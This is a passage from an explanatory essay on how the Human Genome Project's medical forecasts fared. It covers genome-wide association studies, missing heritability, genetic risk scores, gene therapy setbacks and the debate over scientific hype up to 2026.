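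The consortium justified its threshold of 5 × 10⁻⁷ with the same formula. It supposed that the genome has about a million independent regions and that perhaps ten of them contain a detectable gene for a given disease, which makes the prior odds for any one region 1 in 100,000. With a power of 0.5, the odds that a positive result is true are 10⁻⁵ × 0.5 ÷ (5 × 10⁻⁷) = 10, or 10 to 1 in favour. With a threshold of 0.05, they would be 10,000 to 1 against. Geneticists later settled on a stricter threshold of 5 × 10⁻⁸.

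A strict threshold requires researchers to study a great many people, especially when effects are small. Manolio and colleagues give a rule of thumb that the required sample grows with the square of 1/(odds ratio − 1). Finding a variant with an odds ratio of 1.1 therefore takes about 25 times as many people as finding one with an odds ratio of 1.5.

Geneticists had proposed such studies in 1996, but they couldn't run them until they had affordable chips, a map of common human variation for choosing which variants to put on the chips, and DNA from thousands of well-diagnosed patients. The genome sequence made the map much easier to draw, but researchers still had to recruit the patients. This accounts for several years of the delay.

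One of the first successes, in 2005, was misleadingly easy. With only 96 patients and 50 controls, researchers found a variant with a large effect on age-related macular degeneration, an eye disease. By 2009, five regions of the genome accounted for about half of that disease's heritability. If diabetes and heart disease had worked the same way, Collins's predictions for 2010 would have been fairly accurate.

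### Seven diseases in 2007

The consortium brought together more than 50 research groups and published its main results in June 2007. It recruited about 2,000 patients with each of seven diseases: bipolar disorder, coronary artery disease, Crohn's disease (an inflammation of the gut), hypertension, rheumatoid arthritis, type 1 diabetes and type 2 diabetes. It compared each group of patients with the same 3,000 controls; a separate control group of that size for each disease would have required 21,000 people. Half of the shared controls came from a study of people born in Britain in one week of 1958, and the other half were blood donors.

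Sharing the controls was risky, since some of them must have had one of the diseases or been about to get it. The consortium calculated that this would do little harm. If 5 percent of the controls were really patients, the study would lose about as much statistical power as if its sample were cut by 10 percent.

Ancestry was potentially a bigger problem. If a larger share of the patients than of the controls came from the north-west of Britain, for example, any variant common in the north-west would appear to cause the disease. The consortium left out 153 people with non-European ancestry and checked how variants differed across 12 British regions. It found 13 places in the genome with strong geographical differences, including the gene that lets adults digest milk, but none of them matched a place it had linked to a disease.

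The consortium found 24 strong links:

| Disease | Strong links found |
|---|---|
| Crohn's disease | 9 |
| Type 1 diabetes | 7 |
| Rheumatoid arthritis | 3 |
| Type 2 diabetes | 3 |
| Coronary artery disease | 1 |
| Bipolar disorder | 1 |
| Hypertension | 0 |

These results held up far better than those of the candidate-gene studies, giving geneticists a method they could trust after years of false leads. About half of the results confirmed earlier findings. By the time of publication, other teams had retested about ten of the new findings, and all but one clearly held up.

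Most of the effects, however, were small. The odds ratios for people with one copy of a risky version were mostly between about 1.2 and 1.6, although one region that governs the immune system had an odds ratio of 5.5 for type 1 diabetes. The evidence linking a region called 9p21 to coronary artery disease was strong, but the effect was weak. The risky letter made up 55 percent of the copies in patients and 47 percent in controls, and the probability of so large a difference arising by chance was about 2 in 10¹⁴.

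The study was also too small to find most of the variants involved. It had an 80 percent chance of detecting a common variant with a relative risk of 1.5, but only a 43 percent chance at 1.3. *Optimizing the Power of Genome-Wide Association Studies* reported in 2010 that many variants with odds ratios below 1.5 remained undetected. Genes could still affect blood pressure, but the zero for hypertension meant that no common variant was likely to have a large effect, which was bad news for anyone hoping to find a few genes and design a drug for each. A later history, *The Fortunes of Genomic Medicine*, calls the consortium's results "distinctly double-edged".

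### What one variant does to John's risk

In Collins's imagined check-up, John learned that his lifetime risk of coronary disease was 70 percent, or 2.5 times the average, which puts the average at 28 percent. If a man at average risk has one common variant with an odds ratio of 1.3, which is fairly strong for a common variant, his odds rise from 0.389 (28/72) to 0.506 (0.389 × 1.3). His risk becomes 0.506 ÷ 1.506, or about 34 percent.

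So 34 of every 100 men with the variant would get heart disease, compared with 28 of every 100 without it. A doctor would tell both groups not to smoke and to watch their cholesterol. John's result of 70 percent would frighten most people, but 34 percent is only six points above the risk for men without the variant.

The consortium's strongest finding for heart disease was the 9p21 region, with an odds ratio of 1.47 for one copy of the risky letter and 1.9 for two. These ratios compare carriers with people who have no copies, but the average man has about one. Judging by how common the letter was among the controls, about 28 percent of people have no copies, 50 percent have one and 22 percent have two. If the average lifetime risk is 28 percent, the risks for these three groups are roughly 22, 29 and 34 percent.

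Even this probably overstates the effect, because the consortium had favoured patients with severe disease or a strong family history. In a study that followed healthy American women for 12 years, each copy of the letter raised the rate of heart attacks, strokes and related events by only about 16 percent.

### A hundred variants against one question

The obvious remedy was to add the variants up. Paynter, Chasman and colleagues (2010), in *Association Between a Literature-Based Genetic Risk Score and Cardiovascular Events in Women*, tried this in 19,313 white American women who were healthy when the study began. They took 101 variants from published genome-wide studies, all linked to cardiovascular disease or to risk factors such as cholesterol, blood pressure and diabetes. Each woman's score was the number of DNA letters she carried that were linked to higher risk, and scores ranged from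 73 to 125.

Over a median of 12.3 years, the women had 777 heart attacks, strokes, artery-opening procedures and deaths from cardiovascular disease. The ten-year risk was 3 percent in the third of women with the lowest scores and 3.7 percent in the third with the highest. The difference disappeared once Paynter and colleagues adjusted for the usual risk factors, such as age, smoking, blood pressure and cholesterol.

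They also calculated the c index, which is the probability that a woman who later had one of these events scored higher than a woman who didn't. Tossing a coin would give 0.5. The genetic score alone gave 0.523, while age alone gave 0.701. The usual risk factors together gave 0.793, with or without the genetic score.

At the start of the study, the women had also reported whether either parent had had a heart attack before age 60. Those who said yes later had events at 1.57 times the rate of the others, after adjustment for the usual risk factors. *A Detailed Family History of Myocardial Infarction and Risk of Myocardial Infarction* cites a similar figure, 1.6, from 12 studies combined. In 2010 a doctor could learn more about a woman's risk by asking about her parents, which was free, than by testing her for 101 variants. The answer wasn't a great predictor either, since adding it raised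 the c index only from 0.793 to 0.796.

The test was somewhat unfavorable to the genetic score. Paynter and colleagues gave every variant the same weight because nobody yet had stable estimates of each one's effect. Many of the variants were included because they raise cholesterol or blood pressure, so adjusting for each woman's levels removed much of their effect. A score might be more useful for a 20-year-old whose cholesterol hasn't risen yet, or if it included more variants. A later score with 1.7 million variants predicted heart disease about as well as a combination of smoking, diabetes, weight and hypertension, according to *Shared mechanisms between coronary heart disease and depression*.

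But the study was a fair test of what a doctor could have offered John in 2010. In these women, 72 of the 101 variants showed their published effect again. Researchers had found real genetic causes of heart disease and its risk factors, but the variants were still almost useless for prediction.

### Missing heritability

The puzzle was especially clear for human height, which is easy to measure. Family studies put its heritability at about 80 percent. By 2009, researchers had tested tens of thousands of people and found at least 40 regions of the genome that affect height, but together these explained only about 5 percent of the differences in height between people. Geneticists called the gap missing heritability, and Manolio and colleagues compared it to dark matter, which astronomers can detect by its influence but can't see.

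They found similar gaps for most of the diseases and traits they listed. The table gives some of their figures, but the percentages are only roughly comparable because the underlying studies measured heritability in different ways.

| Disease or trait | Regions found by 2009 | Share of heritability explained |
|---|---|---|
| Age-related macular degeneration | 5 | 50% |
| Crohn's disease | 32 | 20% |
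| Lupus | 6 | 15% |
| Type 2 diabetes | 18 | 6% |
| Height | 40 | 5% (of all differences between people) |
| Early heart attack | 9 | 2.8% |

Natural selection may explain why macular degeneration is unusual. A variant that greatly raises the risk of a serious disease tends to leave its carriers with fewer children, so it stays rare or dies out, while variants with weak effects can become common. Macular degeneration usually begins long after people have had their children, so selection would act only weakly against its variants. But this explanation is incomplete, because many people also get heart disease late in life. It also explains only why effects are small, not why so much of the heritability was missing.

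Manolio and colleagues discussed several explanations for the gap. A very large number of common variants might have effects too weak for existing studies to detect. There might be rarer variants with larger effects that the chips didn't measure, or larger rearrangements of DNA. Genes might interact, so that their combined effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. Or the family studies might have overestimated heritability by counting the effects of a shared environment as genetic.

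Rare variants would have helped medicine most. Manolio and colleagues calculated that 20 variants, each with a frequency of 1 percent and an odds ratio of 3, would account for most of the tendency of type 2 diabetes to run in families. An odds ratio of 3 is large enough to be worth telling patients about, and drug companies could investigate 20 variants one by one.

Most of the missing heritability lay in common variants with very weak effects. For height, a study of more than 180,000 people raised the number of regions linked to it to 180, which explained just over 10 percent of the differences, according to *Quantitative Genetics in the Genomics Era*. *A saturated map of common genetic variants associated with human height* (Yengo and colleagues, 2022) combined data from 5.4 million people and found 12,111 variants. These explained 40 percent of the differences in height among people of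 European ancestry, but only 10 to 20 percent among people of other ancestries, who made up about a quarter of the sample. The variants fell into 7,209 segments that together covered about a fifth of the genome.

Whole-genome sequencing has since accounted for most of the heritability that was still missing. *Estimation and mapping of the missing heritability of human phenotypes* (Wainschtein, Zhang and colleagues, 2026; published online November 2025) used the full genome sequences of 347,630 people of European ancestry in the UK Biobank, a large British research database. Its method measures whether unrelated people who share slightly more of their DNA also resemble each other slightly more in a trait, which doesn't require identifying particular variants.

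On average across 34 traits and diseases, the sequences accounted for about 88 percent of the heritability that Wainschtein and colleagues estimated from relatives in the same database. Common variants accounted for 68 percentage points of this and rarer variants for 20. The estimated heritability of height was 71 percent from the sequences and 88 percent from relatives. The corresponding figures were 40 and 60 percent for type 2 diabetes, and 23 and 30 percent for chronic heart disease. The estimates from relatives for the two diseases are very uncertain, with standard errors of at least 10 percentage points.

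Although the heritability is somewhere in the sequence, Wainschtein and colleagues could trace only part of it to specific variants. The variants they identified explained, on average, 31 percent of the heritability due to common variants and 11 percent of that due to rare ones. For most of the common diseases they examined, they couldn't tell whether rare variants contributed at all.

Some of the missing heritability may never have existed. Young (2019), in *Solving the missing heritability problem*, warned that more sequencing wouldn't remove the assumptions behind twin studies, such as that identical twins' environments are no more alike than those of fraternal twins. A commentary, *The missing heritability question is now (mostly) answered*, compares three newer methods that each put average heritability at about 30 percent, and argues that estimates based on relatives can include environmental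 effects. According to *The Good News Is That One Side Has Definitively Won*, people who believed the high estimates and those who doubted them both say the sequencing study settled the matter, but they disagree about what it showed.

For medicine, the size of each variant's effect matters more than the debate about how much heritability the variants explain. Even if geneticists had explained all of it in 2010, doctors would have had a list of thousands of variants, few of which made much difference to any one patient.

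### From a region to a drug

In 2001, researchers expected type 2 diabetes to involve five to ten genes, or perhaps more. The British consortium found three regions linked to the disease in 2007, and researchers had 18 by 2009. *Genetic drivers of heterogeneity in type 2 diabetes pathophysiology* (Suzuki, Hatzikotoulas and colleagues, 2024) covered more than 2.5 million people, 428,452 of whom had the disease. It found 1,289 separate signals in 611 regions, according to *Advances in Metabolomics*. The number of regions is about 60 times the upper end of the range expected in 2001.

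Researchers sorted the genetic signals for diabetes into eight groups with different links to weight, blood pressure, blood fats and other traits. Others had already separated variants that affect how the pancreas releases insulin from variants that make the body resist it. A drug that corrects one of these problems may do little for the other, so a single drug for diabetes was probably too simple a goal.

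Linking a region to a disease also often didn't show which gene was involved. More than 80 percent of the variants that early genome-wide studies linked to diseases and traits lie outside the parts of genes that code for proteins. When a variant changes a protein, as in sickle cell disease, scientists know at once which gene is involved and often what has gone wrong. A variant outside the coding parts more often changes how much of a protein a cell makes. Many of the diabetes variants do this in the islets of the pancreas, the clusters of cells that produce insulin, according to *The Genetic Landscape of Diabetes Mellitus*. To find that out, scientists had to study the right cells, which they couldn't identify from the GWAS results alone.

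Researchers could also easily pick the wrong gene. One of the consortium's three diabetes regions lies inside a gene called FTO. Variants there raise the risk of diabetes mainly by making people heavier, and for years many scientists assumed that FTO was responsible and studied what its protein does. In 2014 and 2015, researchers found that the variants appear to work largely by changing the activity of two other genes, IRX3 and IRX5, hundreds of thousands of DNA letters away. A company that had started developing an FTO drug in 2007 could have spent seven years on the wrong target.

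Larger samples don't solve this problem. Yengo and colleagues studied 5.4 million people and still wrote that connecting the regions to particular genes and variants would take further work. They found that researchers can detect the broad biological processes behind height with much smaller samples than they need to identify the genes.

A team that identifies the right gene still has to learn whether a drug should raise or lower the gene's activity, whether a chemical can reach the gene's protein, and what else the protein does in the body. It then has to run clinical trials, which most drugs fail. Developing a drug typically takes a little over a decade, so a company that chose its target from the 2007 results would have been ready to sell the drug around 2020 if nothing went wrong. Because the search for genes had started six years late, the forecast of new gene-based drugs for diabetes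 by 2020 left almost no room for setbacks.

Still, Collins was right that a variant with a small effect can lead to a good drug target. In the women whom Paynter and colleagues studied, the risky version of KCNJ11 raised the odds of diabetes by only about 9 percent. Yet the gene codes for part of the channel targeted by sulphonylureas, a class of diabetes drugs from the 1950s. PPARG, the other candidate gene that held up, codes for the target of another class of diabetes drugs, which reached the market in the 1990s. In both cases, though, doctors were already using the drugs when geneticists found the variants, and picking out a new target from hundreds of regions was much harder than recognising a known one.

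### Gene therapy's separate setback

Gene therapy failed for different reasons. It mainly targeted single-gene diseases, for which scientists often already knew the faulty gene. In these cases the hard part was getting a working copy of the gene into enough of a patient's cells without causing harm, and a complete genome sequence helped little with that.

In September 1999, Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old from Arizona, joined a safety trial at the University of Pennsylvania. He had a mild form of ornithine transcarbamylase deficiency, in which the liver can't properly clear ammonia from the blood, and he controlled it with drugs and a strict diet. The researchers hoped eventually to treat babies with the severe form, which is often fatal. They injected Gelsinger with a weakened cold virus that carried a working copy of the gene. His immune system reacted violently to the virus, his organs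 failed, and he died four days after the injection.

The FDA found that the researchers had treated Gelsinger even though his ammonia level was above the trial's limit, and that they had not promptly reported serious side effects in earlier volunteers. The leader of the research also had a financial stake in a company that stood to profit from it. Officials halted the university's gene therapy trials, and regulators scrutinized other institutions' trials much more closely. About three months after Gelsinger's death, Collins and Jegalian published their forecast that gene therapy would be a common treatment for some conditions by 2010 to 2020.

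The next setback came from a gene therapy that worked. Boys with X-linked severe combined immunodeficiency (SCID) have almost no immune system because of a fault in one gene. Without treatment, they usually die of infections in infancy. A bone marrow transplant can save them, but many have no well-matched donor. Doctors in Paris took stem cells from the boys' own bone marrow, used a virus to insert a working copy of the gene, and returned the cells. In April 2000, two months before the White House ceremony, they reported that the first patients had developed working immune systems. A team in London then had similar success.

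In 2002, one of the boys in Paris developed leukaemia. By the end of 2007, five of the 20 boys in the two trials had developed it, and one had died. The virus inserted the new gene at unpredictable places in each cell's DNA. In most of the five, it landed near LMO2, a gene that can drive leukaemia, and a strong genetic switch in the virus turned LMO2 on. In January 2003, after the second case, the FDA suspended American trials that used this kind of virus in blood stem cells.

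For a boy with no matched donor, a one in four chance of leukaemia, which doctors could usually treat, might still have been better than the alternatives. But few patients with milder diseases would have accepted that risk. Researchers spent much of the next decade building viruses without the strong switch and testing others that rarely insert themselves into a patient's DNA. Most of today's gene therapies use one of these two kinds of virus.

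## How scientists judged the promises from 2010 onward

By the tenth anniversary of the White House ceremony, the first of the dated promises had reached its deadline. In April 2010 Collins, by then director of the National Institutes of Health, wrote in *Nature* that the Human Genome Project had "not yet directly affected the health care of most individuals". He also cited some successes, including powerful new drugs for some cancers, tests that showed whether a patient with breast cancer needed chemotherapy, and accurate predictions of how patients would respond to more than a dozen drugs.

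Collins still gave his own slide of forecasts for 2010 full marks, "with some caveats". That was generous, even though the slide left out his boldest claims. He had predicted that many family doctors would begin to practise genetic medicine, which is hard to reconcile with how little the project had affected most people's care.

He also expected the cost of sequencing a genome to fall below $1,000 within three to five years, and thought much of the missing heritability would probably turn up as the technology improved. In *A genome story*, another anniversary piece, Collins was vaguer about medicine. He hoped for a growing list of health benefits over one or two decades, "or however long it takes". By August he was saying that many early predictions had been prematurely hyped, according to Reuters' *Ten years on, genomic revolution only just starting* (2010).

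### The First Law of Technology

Collins explained the slow start with what he called the First Law of Technology, which is that people always overestimate a new technology's short-term effects and underestimate its long-term ones. Others call it Amara's law, after the futurist Roy Amara. By citing it, Collins could concede the disappointment and still insist that the promise of a revolution in health "remains quite real".

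The law's claim that people overestimate a technology's short-term effects described 2010 well. Its claim that they underestimate the long-term effects was another forecast, which nobody could test yet. The law also doesn't specify where the short term ends, so a believer can answer any disappointment by saying that the long term hasn't arrived. In 1999 Collins and Jegalian predicted new drugs for diabetes within 20 years. According to the law, that forecast was too bold if 20 years is the short term and too timid if it's the long term. People also tend to quote the law about technologies that eventually succeeded, because failed ones rarely get anniversary articles.

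The law is still a useful reminder that early disappointment is weak evidence against a technology. The same 1999 article was about three decades too pessimistic about when scientists would be able to predict protein shapes. It's easy to remember only the first half of the law, but someone who took all of it seriously would expect less from a new technology in the next five years and rather more in the next thirty.

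### Late, or on the wrong track?

Wade (2010) wrote in *A Decade Later, Genetic Map Yields Few New Cures*, a front-page *New York Times* article published in June, that the search for the genetic causes of common illnesses was "almost back to square one". He cited the study in which 101 genetic variants predicted women's heart disease less well than their family histories did. He also wrote that the genome had transformed basic biology. Harold Varmus, a former director of the National Institutes of Health, called genomics "a way to do science, not medicine".

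In October the science writer Stephen Hall asked in Scientific American's *Revolution Postponed* (2010) whether the medicine was merely late or geneticists had been using the wrong strategy. Eric Lander, one of the genome project's leaders, thought it was merely late. He told Wade that researchers had linked some 850 places in the genome to common diseases, which he felt had vindicated the search for common variants.

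Other geneticists thought that search had been a mistake. Walter Bodmer, one of the first to propose the genome project, called the search "scientifically wrong". Mary-Claire King and Jon McClellan of the University of Washington suspected that many of the links weren't real, and argued that the mutations that mattered most were rare. Botstein, who had warned in 1985 that the human sequence alone would be unreadable, called the $138 million catalogue of common variants a "magnificent failure".

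These critics turned out to be mostly wrong about the biology. The links proved real, and in the large sequencing study published in 2025, common variants accounted for more than three times as much heritability as rare ones. But the critics were right that common variants had done little for patients, and they had an impressive example of a different approach. Helen Hobbs and Jonathan Cohen in Dallas thoroughly examined about 3,500 people, picked out those with extreme cholesterol levels, and sequenced genes already known to affect cholesterol. They found two mutations that disable the gene PCSK9. African Americans with either mutation had 28 percent less "bad" cholesterol and an 88 percent lower risk of coronary heart disease. By 2010 drug companies were already testing ways to block the gene.

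A reader who followed this argument in 2010 would have learned correctly that the medicine was behind schedule, but might have wrongly believed this was because common variants were a dead end.

### Venter's later judgements

In July 2010 the German magazine *Der Spiegel* asked Venter whether the project had brought very little medical benefit so far. "Close to zero to put it precisely," he answered, as quoted in Medical Museion's *Venter's dismissal of the medical implications of genomics*. He said scientists had learned nothing from the genome "other than probabilities". Triablogue's *Venter on the human genome* (2010) reprinted another part of the interview, in which he called the idea of drugs tailored to each person's genome one of the "silly naïve notions" of the time. Ten years earlier he had told the White House audience that genome research had created the potential to end deaths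 from cancer.

Venter had been the public project's rival, so he wasn't a neutral judge. His "close to zero" also seems too low given the drugs and tests Collins listed. But Venter's and Collins's assessments are closer than they look, because Varmus thought most of the important changes in medical practice had come from discoveries made before the genome was sequenced.

Venter was more hopeful in Scientific American's *Craig Venter*, an interview he gave about a month before his death in April 2026. "What we dreamed about 25 years ago is now doable," he said, though he had never thought it would take that long. He blamed geneticists for believing that single-letter changes explained everything, and the National Institutes of Health for paying to sequence more genomes instead of studying people's traits in full. In January he had helped start a genomics firm that, like his company in 2000,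 stood to gain if he was right.

### Exaggerated timing

Scientists who agreed that the promises had failed disagreed about why. Evans, a medical geneticist, and three colleagues thought the main fault was the timing. Their paper, *Deflating the genomic bubble* (Evans, Meslin and colleagues, 2011), compared genomics to the South Sea and dot-com bubbles, in which investors expected far more than the companies could deliver. The four researchers expected genomics to benefit health greatly in the end, but called claims of near-term applications "too often unrealistic and ultimately counterproductive". One of the four, Theresa Marteau, had doubted in 2000 that genetics would revolutionise medicine.

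Part of their argument was that doubling or halving a small risk gives patients and doctors little reason to do anything differently. An American's lifetime risk of Crohn's disease, for example, is about 1 in 1,000, and a genetic test might change that to 1 in 500 or 1 in 2,000. For common diseases, everyone is at high risk, so advice about diet and exercise is worth giving to everyone, whatever their genes.

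They also pointed out that if genetic results did change people's behaviour, good news might do harm. John, the imaginary patient in Collins's 1999 lecture, stopped smoking because he learned that his risk of lung cancer was high, but a smoker told his risk was low might keep smoking. Evans and colleagues wanted more money for research on changing behaviour, more careful claims from scientists, and good evidence before doctors adopted new tests. Evans feared a backlash that would hurt the field, according to UNC Lineberger's *Promise of genomics research needs a realistic view* (2011).

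### The attack on precision medicine

By the mid-2010s many of the same hopes had a new name, precision medicine, which means fitting prevention and treatment to a person's genes and other individual data. The physician Joyner and the epidemiologist Paneth (2019) argued in the *Journal of Clinical Investigation* that its basic assumptions were unsound. They checked each of the six benefits shown in a diagram from Collins's 1999 lecture.

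| Benefit expected in 1999 | Joyner and Paneth's verdict in 2019 |
|---|---|
| Finding the genes behind disease | Common diseases involve hundreds of variants that together explain little |
| Diagnosis and prediction | Useful for a few strong variants, such as those in BRCA genes; adds little for heart disease |
| Matching drugs to genes | Prevents some rare, serious reactions; no benefit in trials of dosing for warfarin, a blood thinner |
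| Prevention | A review of 18 studies gave no support to the idea that learning genetic risks changes behaviour |
| Gene therapy | Impressive for several rare diseases but very expensive; largely abandoned for common ones |
| New drugs from understanding the defect | Few targets from genome-wide studies; modest effects and huge costs in cystic fibrosis |

Their criticism of John's story is hard to answer. Smoking raises the risk of lung cancer 20- to 100-fold. John's gene was supposed to raise it sixfold, but nobody since 1999 had found a gene that does. If the danger of smoking hadn't persuaded him to quit, it's unclear why a much smaller genetic risk would.

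They were less convincing about drugs. They gave genome-wide studies no credit for PCSK9 because the clues came from rare families. That's fair, but Collins's broader claim was that understanding a genetic defect would lead to treatments, and PCSK9 supports that claim whichever method found the gene. Their view of cystic fibrosis drugs was also soon out of date, because a much more effective combination reached patients later in 2019.

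The critique and the replies to it often concern different patients. Feero, Collins and another colleague (2010) noted in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that a growing number of clinical guidelines recommended genomic tests or treatments. A guideline can recommend a test because it helps the small group of patients who need it. Joyner and Paneth instead asked whether genomics had improved the health of the whole population, and they found no effect on life expectancy or any other measure of public health.

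### Modesty about big data

Emmert-Streib and colleagues applied a similar test. They plotted life expectancy and cancer death rates in the United States, Australia, Germany and Finland, and looked for a change after the project ended. The trends of the 1980s and 1990s continued.

This is a reasonable test of Clinton's promise, because a revolution in the treatment of most diseases should show up in national statistics. But it would miss almost any smaller advance. If a new drug added 20 years to the lives of people with a disease that affects one person in 3,000, average life expectancy would rise by 20/3,000 of a year, or about two and a half days. The trends also can't show what would have happened without the project, since cancer deaths might have stopped falling for lack of new treatments.

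Some scientists objected more generally to the genome project's style of science. Emmert-Streib and colleagues complained that the project had tested no biological hypothesis. They wanted "modesty, honesty and realism" about what such projects would achieve, and recommended dividing the money among many small groups. Sydney Brenner, who won a Nobel Prize in 2002, had made a related complaint in MIT Technology Review's *The Human Genome, a Decade Later* (2010). He said that large-scale data collection had "corrupted" biologists by encouraging them to think that if they gathered enough data, "it will all work out".

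The Dallas study partly supports this view, since Hobbs and Cohen chose their patients and genes using what they knew about cholesterol. But small groups have benefited greatly from the Human Genome Project. Collins estimated that the search for the cystic fibrosis gene had cost $50 million, and that by 2010 a good graduate student could have done it in a few days using the public databases. Emmert-Streib and colleagues' argument about honesty was stronger than their argument about funding.

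### A mistaken view of causes

The biologist Berkowitz, writing in The Conversation (2020), blamed the belief that single genes cause common diseases. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, leading journals published claims to have found single genes for bipolar disorder, schizophrenia and alcoholism. Researchers soon retracted the claims, or others failed to reproduce them. Biologists generally knew this, but the newspapers that had reported the claims gave the corrections little coverage.

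This explains the public's expectations better than it explains Collins's. He and his colleagues knew that many common diseases had several genetic causes, but they badly underestimated how many causes there were.

Noble, Noble and Bourret go much further in *We've got biology wrong, and that's why the Human Genome Project failed*. They argue that biologists were wrong to treat genes as the controllers of the body, when the cell controls its genes. Their main evidence is that DNA copied in a purely chemical experiment had about one error per 4,000 letters, whereas living cells correct their copies to no more than one error per ten billion. This shows that DNA depends on the cell's machinery, but it doesn't explain why a diabetes drug took longer than expected, because an inherited variant can still cause disease in a cell that copies it perfectly.

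Evans and colleagues' diagnosis implies that the forecasters needed later dates, while Noble and colleagues' implies that the whole approach was wrong and later dates wouldn't have helped. The evidence favours something closer to Evans's view, at least for single-gene diseases and for drug targets such as PCSK9. Later dates may not be enough for predicting common diseases, because a variant that hardly changes a person's risk won't become more informative with time.

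### The defenders' replies

Some defenders denied that anyone had made extravagant promises. According to Scientific American's *Where's my genome sequence?* (2010), neither Clinton nor the researchers had promised magical cures by then. Lander was angrier, telling MIT Technology Review, "I'd like to see a quote where I ever hyped it," and adding that anyone who had expected cures by 2010 "was smoking something".

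Critics have often made the promises sound worse than they were. Noble and colleagues write that people had predicted genetic cures for all the major diseases by 2010, but Collins's main promises for that year were about tests. In *What Is Your DNA Worth?*, an essay for BuzzFeed News, the science writer David Dobbs credits Collins with saying that cancer deaths could fall to zero, but it was Venter who said it.

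But the hedges don't excuse everything. Collins told reporters in 2000 to "count on" a complete transformation of medicine, and in 2001 he expected scientists to understand the genetic basis of most diseases by 2010. In *Nature*, he blamed the public for expecting "dramatic results overnight", which is a little unfair, since he had put dates on so many of the results himself. Lander may well have been as careful as he said, but the predictions that reached the television news were the less careful ones.

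Another defence is that the project was research infrastructure and succeeded as such. Lander noted that the number of single-gene faults known to cause disease had risen from about 100 to nearly 3,000. The cancer researcher Bert Vogelstein told Scientific American that the project had "radically changed the way we do science". Even harsh critics such as Berkowitz agree about its effect on research. This is a good defence of paying for the project but not of the forecasts, because Clinton and Collins had told the public to expect better medicine as well as better research tools.

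The last reply is that ten years is a short time in medicine. In a letter accompanying Wade's article, Leon Rosenberg of Princeton and Huntington Willard of Duke wrote that major advances, including vaccines, antibiotics and organ transplants, had usually taken 25 years or more to get from discovery to the clinic. Lander pointed out that 60 years had passed between the germ theory of disease and lifesaving antibiotics.

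That's a persuasive reason for patience, but it also counts against the original forecasts, because the history of antibiotics was as well known in 2000 as in 2010. If a discovery usually takes 25 years to become useful to doctors, a forecaster in 2000 should have suggested 2025 and allowed for a good deal longer. Rosenberg and Willard seem to have recognized this, since they asked scientists, "and their leaders especially", to temper their optimism in public.

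### Evidence of exaggeration

In *Spinning the Genome*, Caulfield (2018), a law professor and one of Evans's co-authors, reviewed the evidence on hype, which he defined as inappropriate exaggeration of the importance or potential value of research. He and a colleague had examined more than 600 newspaper articles about genetic research and found that they consistently emphasised benefits and played down risks and limitations. Headlines were twice as likely as the articles to exaggerate a scientific paper's claims moderately or highly. A later study of 774 articles on personalised medicine found the same emphasis on benefits.

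Scientists and universities contribute a lot to the exaggeration that people usually blame on journalists. Sumner and colleagues compared 462 press releases about biomedical and health research with the papers they described. They found exaggerated health advice in 40 percent, exaggerated claims about causes in 33 percent, and exaggerated conclusions from animal research in 36 percent. News stories then repeated much of the exaggeration. In anonymous interviews for another study, senior academics admitted that the social benefits they forecast in grant applications were "charades" or "made-up stories".

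Most of this evidence is indirect, because the press releases and grant applications covered many fields besides genetics, and an article can emphasise benefits without saying anything false. The best evidence that the genome project's leaders exaggerated is still a comparison of their dated forecasts with what had happened by those dates. The studies are more useful for showing that exaggeration is routine, and that people who honestly believe in their work can exaggerate.

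One of the studies found that almost 70 percent of newspaper articles about stem cell research said treatments would reach patients within five to ten years or sooner, and that most of the optimistic timelines came from scientists. Geneticists have made forecasts over similar periods. In 2003 Collins predicted that researchers would find the major genes for common diseases within five to seven years. In 2025 the statistical geneticist Peter Donnelly admitted in Tech Brew's *The Human Genome Project's legacy is still yielding new advances* that for many years "we've overstated the impact" on people's health. He then predicted "a really big impact over the next five or 10 years".

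Donnelly may be right this time. Sequencing is far cheaper than it was in 2000, and geneticists have studied millions of people. But he also runs a genomics company, and a forecast of five to ten years is convenient because it is soon enough to attract investors and far enough away that few people will check it.

Some people involved in these projects think high expectations do some good. *The UK's 100,000 Genomes Project* draws on interviews about a British plan to sequence 100,000 genomes by 2017. Some interviewees thought the target was far too optimistic, while others thought it pushed people to solve practical problems that would otherwise have delayed the work. A leader who needs to mobilise hundreds of laboratories therefore has a reason to choose an ambitious date, so outsiders shouldn't treat that date as an unbiased estimate.

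### From one project to forecasts in general

Dobbs extended the complaint about the genome project to a century of genetics. Biologists were already claiming in 1927 that genetics would cure cancer. In 1940 the physician Madge Macklin promised that doctors would tell patients what diseases they were about to have and begin treatment before the first symptoms. In 1967 the geneticist Joshua Lederberg expected gene therapy "within a few years". Dobbs suggested that readers respond to such claims with "Interesting if true", which was the oceanographer Henry Bigelow's reply when his brother wrote that he had seen what was almost certainly a donkey fly past in a hurricane.

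Dobbs chose predictions that had failed, so his list can't show how often geneticists are wrong. It does show that they had long been making promises like those of 2000.

The evolutionary biologist C. Brandon Ogbunu described how the period affected him in *The Human Genome and the Making of a Skeptical Biologist*, published in Scientific American two decades after the first draft. In 2001 he was a student working on the National Institutes of Health campus, where people were comparing the draft to the moon landing. His supervisor, the bacterial geneticist Susan Gottesman, barely mentioned it and kept working on *E. coli*. That autumn, at an interview for graduate and medical school, a virologist who worked on gene therapy advised him to "cash in on the human genome craze". Ogbunu asked whether the virologist planned to change direction after the death of Jesse Gelsinger, who had been close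 to Ogbunu in age.

His scepticism therefore began before the genome project could have disappointed anyone. He attributes it to Gelsinger's death, his politics, his upbringing and Gottesman's example. One scientist's recollections can't show how common this was, but they suggest that the slow decade that followed confirmed a scepticism some biologists already had.

Ogbunu now thinks that some of his scepticism was "poorly founded and misguided". He writes that technology from the project has changed almost every field of biology, and that sequencing is now cheap enough for people who study rainbow trout to use. He stands by his doubts about disease, because "genes for" an illness often don't cause it, and many patients have no identifiable genetic predisposition. He still advises young scientists to "ignore the fads and big announcements".

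## What genomics had delivered by 2026

The Human Genome Project's clearest success was cheap DNA sequencing. NHGRI estimates that sequencing the first human genome cost between $500 million and $1 billion, and that a second would have cost about $50 million in 2003. By 2006 the cost was about $14 million, and by late 2015 it was below $1,500. DataHub's *The Evolution of DNA Sequencing Costs* uses NHGRI data to show a fall from over $95 million in 2001 to $525 in 2022, which means the cost halved about every 14 months.

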